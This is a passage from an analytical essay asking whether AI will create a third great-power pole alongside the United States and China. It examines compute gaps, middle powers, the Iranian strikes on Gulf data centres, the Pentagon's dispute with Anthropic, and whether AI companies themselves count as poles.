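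China also has a lot of compute in absolute terms. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were about a third of its total, it had roughly two million at the end of 2025. That is a small share of the world's supply, but probably more than enough for the military tasks that benefit most from AI. Beyond some point, more compute would mainly help economic growth and research, and would strengthen the armed forces only later.

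Neither gap seems large enough for the United States to discount China in a short war. It would still have to reckon with China's nuclear and conventional forces even if China's AI were much worse. In a long rivalry, the compute gap is the more important of the two, since it is closer to what Copeland calls potential power. The case for the United States as the only AI pole is therefore stronger for 2035 than for 2026.

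### Talks between two governments

The two governments have started to negotiate bilaterally about AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, around the time of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, even though Donald Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails. According to China's account of the leaders' talks, which Stan (2026) describes in *‘Always under human control’*, the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

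The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and that the White House said they had settled on the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a risk that both countries share, but expected them to keep competing.

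Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

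These meetings are evidence of whom each government considers its main rival, and the two governments have better information about each other's AI than outsiders do. The meetings are weaker evidence that no other country counts as a pole. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on their nuclear arsenals in 1969 without Britain, France or China, which already had nuclear weapons. Two governments may leave out other countries because they are unimportant, or because a deal between two is easier to reach.

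Roytburg reports that Beijing has also been courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. China may hope that countries that adopt its models will side with it later, which would expand its camp without creating another pole.

### Why AI that improves AI favours the leaders

Segal thinks the gap between the AI powers and the countries following them could grow. If developing a model continues to need huge amounts of energy, compute and capital, and if advanced models can speed up the development of their successors, middle powers may never catch up. These requirements are already rising. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if recent trends continue, the leading machine of 2030 would use two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts of power. Brookings reports that four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) plan to spend a combined $650 billion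 in 2026.

Automated research would add to that advantage. A laboratory with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments. The gain is less than proportional, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, if their models were equally capable. The American laboratory could then use the better models it developed to speed up its later research as well.

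Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If this held for smaller competitors, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would work at about a third of the leader's speed. It would fall further behind every year, however good its engineers were, unless it could copy what the leader had found.

Recursive improvement would separate the United States from China too, and if nothing else intervened it would end with one leader. It therefore supports the claim that there will be at most two AI powers better than the claim that there will be exactly two. China stays close partly because discoveries leak. Parrack concedes that the American lead is an illusion if China can distil American models, steal their weights or copy the algorithms behind them. American laboratories could make their lead last by tightening security, though Parrack doubts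 that they are on course to keep out a determined state.

Leaks would also help other countries. Any government with enough chips can download and run a Chinese open-weight model that is only a few months behind the frontier. That would be enough for many uses, but a country that relies on these models cannot be sure that Chinese developers will publish their next one.

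## The case for counting more: Europe, Britain, the Gulf states and other middle powers

Many governments are trying to build or buy AI that neither Washington nor Beijing could take away from them. Most lead middle powers, states with real economic or technical weight that are not poles, and none can match what American companies spend. Bego (2026), who writes for the British think tank Chatham House, argues in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that they may not need to. Bego accepts that the United States and China lead today, but argues that four trends from 2025 and early 2026 could produce a multipolar AI industry, in which one or two countries would find it much harder to dominate the supply of AI or its use.

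### Four trends towards a multipolar market

Rearmament is the trend with the most money behind it. The EU's members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double what they spent a decade earlier, and a growing share goes to new technology. Venture capital investment in the EU's dual-use AI (systems with both civilian and military uses) rose by about 80% between 2024 and 2025. Cold War military contracts helped Silicon Valley grow, and Bego expects some of today's defence money to strengthen civilian AI in the same way. Experience of war can also make up for a lack of size. By one index, Israel has the seventh-strongest AI industry in the world, though it ranks 29th in GDP and 97th in population. Ukrainian firms can test a drone at the front, modify it and test it again, and several reports suggest that their systems routinely outperform Western ones.

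AI companies have also moved closer to armed forces, a trend that Bego calls "patriotic tech". The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform offers commercial American models to its three million staff. Such ties help a small country direct its few engineers towards shared goals, but they also make foreign customers wary of companies that work closely with Washington. After the Trump administration sanctioned the International Criminal Court, the court's chief prosecutor reportedly lost access to email and other cloud services.

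In February 2025 the Trump administration threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite service while pressing Kyiv to sign a minerals deal. Episodes like this have pushed governments towards "sovereign AI", meaning capabilities that a country at least partly controls itself. By March 2026, 86% of Europeans in one poll thought it plausible that Washington would suddenly restrict Europe's access to critical technology. Bego expects more governments to pay a "sovereignty premium", accepting a more expensive or less advanced product because they trust the supplier. Some have already done so with satellites. Orders for OneWeb, a European network much less mature than Starlink, grew in 2025.

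The last of the four depends on investors deciding that frontier AI will never repay what it costs, which may not happen. Deutsche Bank estimated in 2025 that the largest AI companies would need to make up a shortfall of about $800 billion by 2028 to recover their investments. Bego thinks that if the market fell, money might move to cheaper and often open-source models, and latecomers could buy idle equipment and hire engineers who had lost their jobs. Bego concedes that the strongest companies might instead buy the cheap assets themselves and leave everyone else further behind.

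Bego's argument depends on treating the AI race as three races. Countries compete to build the most advanced models (the frontier), to spread AI through their economies (diffusion) and to find uses for it (application). A country that trains no frontier model can still do well in the other two races, and countries that spread a technology widely have often gained more from it than the country that invented it.

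This distinction supports the best case for counting more than two AI powers. If slightly older models are good enough for most military work, a mid-sized country with good engineers, recent combat experience, a few large data centres and a Chinese open-weight model might get most of the military benefit of AI without reaching the frontier. Counting notable models or measuring shares of the world's compute would then understate how many countries matter.

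The investment figures support this case less than they appear to. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe together raised more than twice as much in the first ten months of 2025 as in the whole of 2024. If European funding grew by only 80%, American funding must have grown faster. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different categories of company, but it does not suggest that Europe is catching up. American investment in defence technology is still about three times that of all the European members of NATO combined.

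### Many sellers, few great powers

Bego writes about a market, which is multipolar if no one or two suppliers dominate it, whereas Copeland's theory counts great powers. Sweden builds and exports its own fighter aircraft, but nobody counts it as a great power. The Soviet Union was one of two poles even though it sold hardly any computers to the rest of the world.

American companies attracted about 75% of the world's venture investment in AI in 2025, according to figures that Bego cites, while the EU attracted 6%, and Britain and China 5% each. Britain equals China on this measure, but venture investment excludes most of China's AI funding. The Chinese government supplied about $56 billion of the estimated $98 billion that went into AI there that year.

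Bego also leaves AGI outside the paper's scope, assumes fairly steady technical progress, and does not assess how useful AI is on the battlefield. These limits are reasonable for advice to businesses, but they exclude the cases in which AI would most change the balance of power.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) considers how the two leading AI powers might treat other countries. If they come to see AI mainly as a weapon, they will restrict their best models and chips to trusted partners, and middle powers will have to choose a patron. If they see it mainly as a product to sell, like oil, a middle power with money can buy from both and play them off against each other. A multipolar market is therefore most likely when AI matters least for war, because the leaders will be less willing to supply other countries if their generals think AI could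 be decisive.

The market has some bearing on war, because a government with its own cloud services and adequate models is harder to coerce in a crisis. If Ukraine had owned a network like Starlink in 2025, the American threat to cut off Starlink would have been empty. Sovereign AI can therefore help a middle power stay neutral or choose its own side, but it does not make the country dangerous to attack.

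### Supplier, ally or pole

AI Frontiers goes too far in concluding that middle powers control neither compute, model weights, nor access to advanced systems. ORF America's *Global AI* describes a supply chain in which a few countries outside the two leaders hold narrow but essential positions, from the most advanced chip factories to specialist materials. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. South Korean companies make most high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is short of.

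A country in such a position can partly block a great power's progress. China has been unable to buy ASML's most advanced machines since 2019, and it still cannot make chips as good as Nvidia's. But the effect is slow, because withholding equipment stops a rival from adding new machines while leaving its existing factories and data centres running.

The veto also weakens with use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese state project to build a version of ASML's machines had made significant breakthroughs. Bego suspects that such reports exaggerate, but takes them as evidence that a country under this kind of pressure will work hard to escape it. China's own leverage may soon weaken in the same way, since its restrictions on processed minerals have led its customers to look for alternatives.

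The supplier also doesn't always decide when to use its veto. Washington led the effort to keep ASML's machines out of China, and it is hard to imagine the Netherlands imposing a similar ban on the United States. A chokepoint can even make its owner less safe. In *Data Center Warfare*, published by the Modern War Institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College suggest that new AI data centres in southern Taiwan could become a target for an invading Chinese army to capture intact.

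The leaders would have to plan differently for suppliers, allies and poles. A government can guard against losing a supplier by building up stocks and developing substitutes. When a rival has an ally, the government has to add the ally's forces and data centres to the rival's. A pole might join either side or neither, and would still be strong enough to affect the outcome or dominate whoever was left. A rich country such as Japan can be both a supplier and an ally without being a pole.

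The table compares the main candidates against the four conditions for a credible third AI power. The ratings are judgements, and no candidate meets all four conditions.

| Candidate | Frontier capability | Control of inputs | Independent decisions | Ability to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Some, chiefly Mistral | Strong in chipmaking equipment, weak in chips and cloud | Weak: each member decides on war | French nuclear forces, under French command |
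| Britain | Strong research, much of it under foreign ownership | Weak | Strong, but closely allied | Nuclear, with American missiles |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Weak without American partners | Strong in capital and energy, none in chips | Limited by the terms of chip deals | Weak: reliant on American protection |
| India | Weak | Weak | Strong | Nuclear |
| Japan | Weak | Strong in chip materials and equipment | Strong, but closely allied | Conventional only |
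| South Korea | Some | Strong in memory | Strong, but closely allied | Conventional only |

### The European Union: enough money and too many commanders

Europe's best-known developer of AI models is the French company Mistral. ASML invested €1.3 billion in it in September 2025, citing Europe's strategic autonomy as a reason. That is a large sum by European standards, but Amazon alone plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Amazon's planned spending is well over a hundred times ASML's investment.

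European countries could afford a frontier programme if they agreed to treat one as a matter of defence, since their combined defence spending is far larger than Amazon's budget. So far they have made smaller moves. The Dutch defence ministry announced in April 2026 that it would build its own cloud for classified data, and the French government is replacing American video-conferencing software. Amazon, Google and Microsoft still hold about 70% of the European cloud market, and Bego warns that some military dependencies could take more than a decade to replace.

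More money would not settle who decides whether the European Union goes to war. Waltz complained in 2000 that the Union could act abroad only with its members' consent, and this is still true of decisions about war. France is the only member with nuclear weapons, and only its president can order their use. An American or Chinese planner would have to guess whether France would risk nuclear war over a data centre in another country.

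That guess may become more important as European data centres move north for cheap power and cold air. Vogt and Kollars describe new sites spreading through Sweden, Norway and Finland as far as Lapland, and they expect Russia to look for ways to threaten them. Much of Europe's computing capacity could end up close to Russia and far from France, which has the EU's only nuclear arsenal.

To become a pole, the EU would need a common authority that could commit both its AI and its armed forces, a nuclear guarantee that outsiders believed, and far more compute than its present share of around 5%. France alone already has that authority, a nuclear arsenal and the AI developer Mistral, but its economy is much smaller than the EU's and it buys its AI chips from the same American companies.

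### Britain: a deterrent without the data centres

Britain contrasts most with the EU. Its prime minister can order the use of nuclear weapons without asking anyone, and at least one of its missile submarines is always at sea. Britain's arsenal is much smaller than Russia's, but like Russia's it would matter in a general war regardless of the quality of British AI.

The submarines carry Trident missiles from a stock that Britain shares with the United States and that American facilities maintain. The United States could not stop a launch tomorrow, but Britain would eventually have to find another missile if American help were withdrawn for many years. As with imported chips, the dependence matters mainly in a long dispute with the supplier.

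Britain has excellent AI researchers and limited control over what they produce. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Alphabet, an American company, owns it. The British government could stop DeepMind's staff from working in Britain, but it could not make Alphabet hand over computers and model weights held in the United States.

The British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, including American ones, for dangerous capabilities. Britain therefore knows more about the frontier than most states do, which can help it judge whether the balance of power is about to shift. But companies give the institute access voluntarily, and testing a model does not mean Britain could use it in a war against the country of the company that owns it.

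Belonging to the American camp also exposes Britain to American pressure. The Trump administration has threatened both Britain and the EU with tariffs if they do not relax their rules on American technology companies. To become a third AI power, Britain would have to accept such penalties, build frontier-scale data centres under its own control and find chips to fill them. Its government has shown little sign of wanting to do this. For now, Britain adds a second nuclear arsenal and a great deal of talent to the American side.

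### The Gulf states: capital, energy and borrowed chips

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and energy on the scale that frontier AI requires, which most middle powers lack. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi as the largest of its kind outside the United States. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, plans more than six gigawatts of data center capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion.

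The UAE plans far more computing capacity than it has built. The first phase in Abu Dhabi, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion, and only its first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, gives these figures and reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in exchange for Nvidia's chips and other advanced American technology. The Emirati company G42 leads the project, and its partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco.

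The Emirati government gave up one of its two possible suppliers in return for access to the other. It also gained some influence, because American companies now have billions of dollars' worth of equipment on its soil and Emirati money is invested in their projects in the United States. In theory it could seize the chips, but it would then get no new ones, no help running those it had seized and no American air defence.

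### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The war with Iran tested the last of these dependencies. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Before sunrise on 1 March, drones hit two data centres in the UAE owned by Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In Bahrain, a strike near a third AWS data centre damaged it. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* identifies the drones used in the UAE as Shahed 136s, which are cheap by military standards, and leaves open whether the Bahrain site was itself a target. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

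The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some places the water used to fight the fires did further damage. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) argues that Amazon's precautions were of limited use. The guards, fences and cameras were there to keep out intruders. Each AWS region also has at least three groups of data centres, known as availability zones, with separate supplies of power and water, so that if one fails, the others take over. The zones are far enough apart for the region to survive a fire or a power cut, but they all lie within 100 kilometres of one another, so one enemy can reach them all.

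Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other parts of the world. Meanwhile, people in the Gulf could not pay for taxis, order food or access their bank accounts, according to Responsible Statecraft. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes the damage as moderate and the disruption as extensive.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that the sites supported enemy military operations, but RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they did. Georgia Tech notes that American rules require cloud companies to keep government and military data in the United States or on American bases unless they have special permission. RUSI suggests that Iran had other motives, such as damaging the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, hurting American companies, and making ordinary people feel the effects of the war. None of these depended on what was on the servers,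 and the sites' American ownership seems to have been enough to make them targets.

The attacks continued into April. On 31 March Iran threatened 18 American companies, and on 2 April the Revolutionary Guards claimed strikes on an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at the Amazon site, as News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reports. Later in April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purporting to show the Stargate UAE construction site. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already been attacked.

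Pakistan brokered a truce that suspended the strikes on 8 April, reportedly without the Gulf states taking part in the talks. Their governments had also lobbied Washington against the war, so they had little say in how it began or paused, though their territory was under fire throughout.

At the end of April, Amazon expected restoring its UAE services to take several more months, according to Dawn's *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September it announced that it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Haranas reports that Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline by then. Most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still access.

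The UAE is now redesigning its campus. Sources told Reuters that the later phases would probably become a network of sites across the country, with some facilities underground and the most sensitive perhaps inside mountains. Planners are adding drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. G42 says work is going ahead as planned.

Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, thinks it is a mistake to read the strikes as the end of the region's AI ambitions. Soliman argues that Iran wanted to make investors hesitate and failed. Both countries have kept building, which supports this view. But a region can remain a good place to invest without being able to defend what investors build there, and Copeland's theory is about defence.

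Iran, which is not a great power, used drones to put an entire cloud region out of action while American forces were stationed nearby. The United States or China could do much more damage. A government weighing an attack on its main rival would not have to worry that the UAE might emerge stronger from the war, because it could destroy the UAE's data centres or threaten to.

The strikes are a harsher test than most countries would face, because Iran is so close, but large data centres are vulnerable anywhere. Vogt and Kollars describe them as big, fixed, expensive and dependent on outside power and water. They think American and Chinese sites are safer because most are inside those countries' own borders, where only the most aggressive attacks would reach them. The near certainty of American retaliation protects a data centre in Texas more than its concrete does. Bahrain and the UAE could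 not make a comparable threat, and Washington's threat on their behalf had not deterred Iran.

Amazon's advice to its customers suggests that any small country that wants sovereign AI also has to choose between security and control. Data and computing work are safest when they can move abroad, as Ukraine found when it kept public services running under Russian attack. But a country whose AI runs abroad needs a foreign government's permission to use it. Large countries can avoid this choice by spreading their data centres over their own territory. To become poles, the Gulf states would need a source of chips that Washington did not control and their own deterrent, probably a nuclear one. Huawei could not supply the chips, because it cannot yet make enough for China.

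### India, Japan and South Korea

India is the most independent of the remaining candidates. It has nuclear weapons, the world's largest population and a long habit of dealing with both camps. It has also built its own digital payment and identity systems, which hundreds of millions of people use, but it is weak in the more advanced technologies between those systems and the frontier. It buys its advanced chips and many of its weapons abroad, and observers thought its high-tech arms underperformed against Pakistan in 2025. The government has since launched a technology fund and expanded its programme for defence start-ups. If its economy keeps growing, India could become a pole by the general tests long before it becomes a third AI power, and it would then affect the threshold for major war much as Russia does.

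Japan's position is nearly the reverse. It has long been strong in making semiconductors and the materials they require, and its government subsidises domestic cloud capacity and AI companies. In 2026 the government also made dual-use technology a priority for public research money. But Japan has no nuclear weapons and relies on the United States to deter China. It would need its own arsenal to count as a pole, and it would probably have to build one before it had frontier models to protect. Few people doubt that Japan has the technical ability, so the decision would be political.

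South Korea ranked third in notable AI models in 2025. It also has a memory-chip industry, and Samsung is one of the few companies besides TSMC that can make advanced processors. Decades of preparing for war with North Korea have given the country a large arms industry with customers in Asia, Europe and the Middle East. On technology alone, it may be the best candidate for its size. But its army has to guard against a nuclear-armed neighbour, and like Japan, it relies on an American security guarantee instead of its own nuclear weapons. If the government lost faith in that guarantee, it might build nuclear weapons, but they would deter attacks on South Korea and have little effect on a war elsewhere.

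### What a pooled programme would need

No middle power qualifies as a pole on its own, but several might try to form one together. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) sets out four strategies. A country can specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one of the superpowers, pool its efforts with other middle powers, or hedge by using several providers. Only pooling could create another pole. A country that specialised would be a supplier, one that aligned would be an ally, and one that hedged would still be a customer, though with more choice.

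On paper, the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea together have the ingredients for another pole: ASML's machines, most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, a second source of advanced processors, two nuclear arsenals and several of the world's largest economies. They control more of the physical supply chain than China does. They have no company that designs chips as good as Nvidia's, and they have far too little compute, but they could narrow both gaps with money and time if the leaders did not pull away too quickly.

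Command would be harder to pool than chips. A shared laboratory could train a frontier model, but the model would be useless in a war if any member could forbid its use. Japan and South Korea depend on American protection, so Washington could ask them to leave the programme and expect them to listen, and it would probably try. When European governments considered buying more weapons at home in 2025, the American secretary of state warned that Washington would take a negative view of any exclusion of American companies. A programme that Washington could break up so easily would have the EU's present difficulty on a larger scale.

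The smallest group that could meet all four conditions would probably have France and Britain at its centre, because they have nuclear weapons. In July 2025 the two governments declared that their nuclear forces, while independent, could be coordinated. They would also have to place frontier-scale data centres on their own territory, agree in advance who could order the models into military use, and credibly threaten a nuclear response to an attack on those data centres. Finally, they would need a supply of chips that would continue during a dispute with the United States, which neither has today.

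## The case for counting leading AI companies

The political analyst Ian Bremmer argues in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* that the internet could end the system of international relations based on territorial states, which dates to the Peace of Westphalia nearly four centuries ago. Bremmer calls the alternative a "technopolar" world, in which technology companies hold power that used to belong to governments. *Technopolarity* (2023), from Bremmer's consultancy Eurasia Group, lists Amazon, Apple, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent among these companies, because they make the rules in the digital spaces they built much as a government does over land. Segal quotes Bremmer's claim that such companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, and adds that they could cut a weaker state off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

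### Money and influence

Governments paid for much of the early work on nuclear physics, space travel and the internet, but companies are paying for AI. Segal compares the roughly $3.3 billion that the US government put into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The ratio is 33 to one, but this exaggerates the gap because it leaves out military research and compares a research budget with investment of every kind. Segal also quotes OpenAI researchers who thought it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country.

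The largest companies now spend on the scale of governments. Bego's paper for Chatham House reports that big American technology companies put more than $300 billion into data centres, computing and other infrastructure in 2025. That is well over half of EU members' combined defence spending that year. But companies can't raise taxes when they overspend, as governments can, so they have to keep growing or keep persuading investors.

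Companies also influence how governments see the race. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls technology companies and investors "power brokers" in the rivalry between the United States and China. Lu sets out much of the argument in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021 a national commission, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and full of industry insiders, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Washington imposed sweeping controls the following year. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests said it would let China take the lead.

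Lu grants that some of these people believed what they said. The companies also disagree with one another. Biden's officials adopted the policy of containing China that Anthropic favours, while Trump's have leaned towards Nvidia's preference for exporting American technology widely. Companies whose fortunes change with the president are lobbying a great power rather than acting as great powers themselves.

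The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between two superpowers and the other among a handful of companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger view, that the only real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American. If so, counting states leaves out the competition that sets the pace of AI development. Even then, the companies may not be poles, because they can compete without fearing conquest.

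### Territory, force, allies and survival

Unlike a pole, an AI company has no territory of its own. Its data centres stand on the land of a state, which can cut off the electricity or send in the police. AI companies also have no armed forces. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, Amazon could advise customers to move their work elsewhere, but it could not shoot down the next drone or threaten Iran with retaliation.

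A company can strengthen a coalition by supplying it, as arms manufacturers do, but a government decides whether the coalition fights. A company can also do little to deter an attacker by staying out of a war. It might profit greatly from a war between the United States and China, but neither country would hold back for fear that the company would conquer whoever survived.

The companies also face a different kind of danger than great powers do. In Copeland's theory, great powers fear one another because no authority can enforce promises between them, but the US government can enforce promises between American companies. If OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, Anthropic may lose its customers and even go bankrupt, but its staff will find other jobs, and it doesn't need to destroy OpenAI first to be safe.

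Bremmer's own account allows for this. A GZERO Media summary of it separates a global security order, which the United States leads, from an economic order with no single leader and a digital order that "isn't quite here yet". Companies are strongest in the digital order, while major war belongs to the security order. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer recalls that he originally sketched three futures, including one in which companies displace governments as the main sovereigns of the digital world. Even in that future, states might still control the armies.

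### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Anthropic's executives on 24 February 2026 and gave them three days to yield, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If they refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or the Pentagon might declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

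Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth also accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The day before, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, not private companies.

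The courts have since split. In August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and struck down a designation made under one law. A Pentagon official insisted afterwards that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

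A great power has no court to turn to when another great power threatens it. Anthropic could turn to two courts, and it partly succeeded because American law also binds the Pentagon. The appeals court had already put the Pentagon's interests ahead of Anthropic's in April, when it declined to suspend the label. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

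Still, the government did not simply get its way. It never used the Defense Production Act, and Anthropic kept both restrictions. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

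Anthropic's leverage over the Pentagon works slowly, like that of a country that exports chips. The company cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, but it trains every new version. The appeals judges thought that the Pentagon could not rely on models "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). However, Hegseth had alternatives, and told Anthropic's executives that many other vendors had never raised concerns like theirs. The company would have been much harder to exclude if nobody else could supply a comparable model.

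### Two companies find flaws in encryption

The government needed the companies again in December. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

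Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, had disclosed the encryption flaws found by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models three days earlier, and found no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

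Two companies thus seem to have discovered knowledge of great military value and passed it to the government, unless American codebreakers already had it and kept it secret. Neither company mentioned a legal order to report what it found, so the government's early warning may have depended on their goodwill. The Pentagon still officially considered one of them a risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI then let officials help decide what the public would learn. They also hurried to protect their own systems, bringing forward a switch to safer encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. A rival state might instead have kept such a flaw secret and used it to read other states' messages. The episode is good evidence that Washington depends on these companies for information, but it does little to show that they are independent of Washington.

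### The Chinese party-state and its companies

In China there is less doubt about who is in charge. Segal acknowledges that companies and the state sometimes want different things, but judges that the Communist Party is "in command", setting long-term strategy and directing private effort towards it. In 2020 new regulations forced Alibaba to cancel the stock-market listing of its affiliate Ant Group. The government later ordered Ant to end its financial business apart from payments, according to the news site 360info. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China has also told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

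The Party has not used this authority to organise a national race to AGI. Lu finds no concerted effort to bring the country's compute under central control, which a state programme on that scale would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have spoken of pursuing AGI, but the term does not appear in the AI+ Initiative, the government's main plan for AI. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to explore ways of developing AGI.

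In both countries, then, a count of poles should include the companies' strength as part of the state's. The two governments differ in how quickly they could turn that strength into military power. No Chinese developer could expect to refuse the army and then win in court. American developers can refuse their government, at least for a while, and it may be slower to mobilise its larger industry. States elsewhere are also trying to increase their control. *Digital Disintegration* describes governments reasserting authority over digital infrastructure, often through selective alliances with the companies that run it.

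### How companies change what governments fear

A company can make war between two great powers more or less likely without being a great power itself. In Copeland's theory, a government takes greater risks the deeper and more inevitable its decline appears, and companies affect how deep and how inevitable it looks.

Leading AI companies affect the rivalry between the United States and China most directly by selling capability abroad. Nvidia calls export controls misguided, and in 2025 the Trump administration let it resume selling H20 chips to China. The decision angered security experts, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes. Such sales make China's position in compute look less hopeless, which should give it less reason to gamble. But they also shorten the American lead, which could alarm Washington. Hosting deals in the Gulf also spread capability, though on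 terms that Washington sets.

Publishing a model's weights goes further, because nobody can recall them. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, identifies open models that close the gap within months as the main way second-tier states obtain advanced AI. How long this lasts depends on how well companies can protect their best models from developers trying to reproduce them cheaply. While it lasts, a lead in models looks more like one of Copeland's oscillations than an endless decline. Beijing seems to value openness. Xi Jinping called for more open-source development at a conference in 2026, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces how that ecosystem grew while American controls tightened.

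Companies can also frighten a government by exaggerating. According to a New Yorker report that Lu cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

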